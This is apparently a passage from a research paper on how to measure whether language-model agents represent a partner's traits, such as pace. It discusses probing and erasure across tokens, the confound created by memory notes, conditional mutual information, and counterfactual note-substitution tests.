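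None of the studies of user traits or language-model teams described above makes this comparison. Holmov and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, and the papers on MAGRPO, CoLLM-CC and BCMAAC evaluate task performance instead of probing for partner traits. None directly estimates how much partner information a value head adds to a language model, or how much each stage of training contributes.

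### Partner information in the context and in memory files

A recurrent agent has to store its partner's pace in its hidden state to use it later. A language model can look back at every message that still fits in its context, so it may not work out the pace until it needs it. A measurement at the last token before an action can therefore give a low reading even if the model could recover the pace from earlier messages. Erasing the pace at that token may also change nothing, because later layers can read it again from the stored activations of earlier tokens. An erasure test has to cover all the tokens that the model can still read.

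Some agents also write notes about their partners in the context or in a file that they read at the start of the next episode. Suppose the kitchen agent writes "this partner is slow" after its first shift. At the start of the second shift, a probe decodes the partner's pace perfectly before the partner has done anything. The agent has just read the pace in its note, so this result doesn't show that the weights or the earlier activations stored it. Any language model that processed the same file would probably give a similar result.

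The experimenter can first measure I(N;P), the information that the text of the notes, N, gives about the partner's traits, P. The activations, Z, then add I(Z;P | N), the information about P that they contain beyond what is in the notes. If the notes give the pace and the activations contain both the pace and the better job, the notes hold 1 bit and the activations add 1 bit. Adding the separate totals of 1 and 2 bits would count the pace twice.

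To see where a reading of the partner's pace comes from, the experimenter can run the same transcript with the note, without it, and with a note about a different partner. If the reading changes to match the substituted note, it comes from the note. If it still matches the partner's actual messages, the network inferred the pace from them. Recording the agent's actions in the same runs would show whether the agent uses the note.

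Writing a note is also an action, so if a note helps the agent on a later shift, the information needed to write it is part of the acting requirement, even if that information doesn't affect the current job. If the designer told the agent to write notes about every partner, the contents of those notes are not evidence that the agent began modelling its partner unprompted. The same reasoning applies to the recurrent state in BCMAAC, which carries information from one turn to the next outside the language model, so the experimenter has to probe that state separately from the model's own layers.
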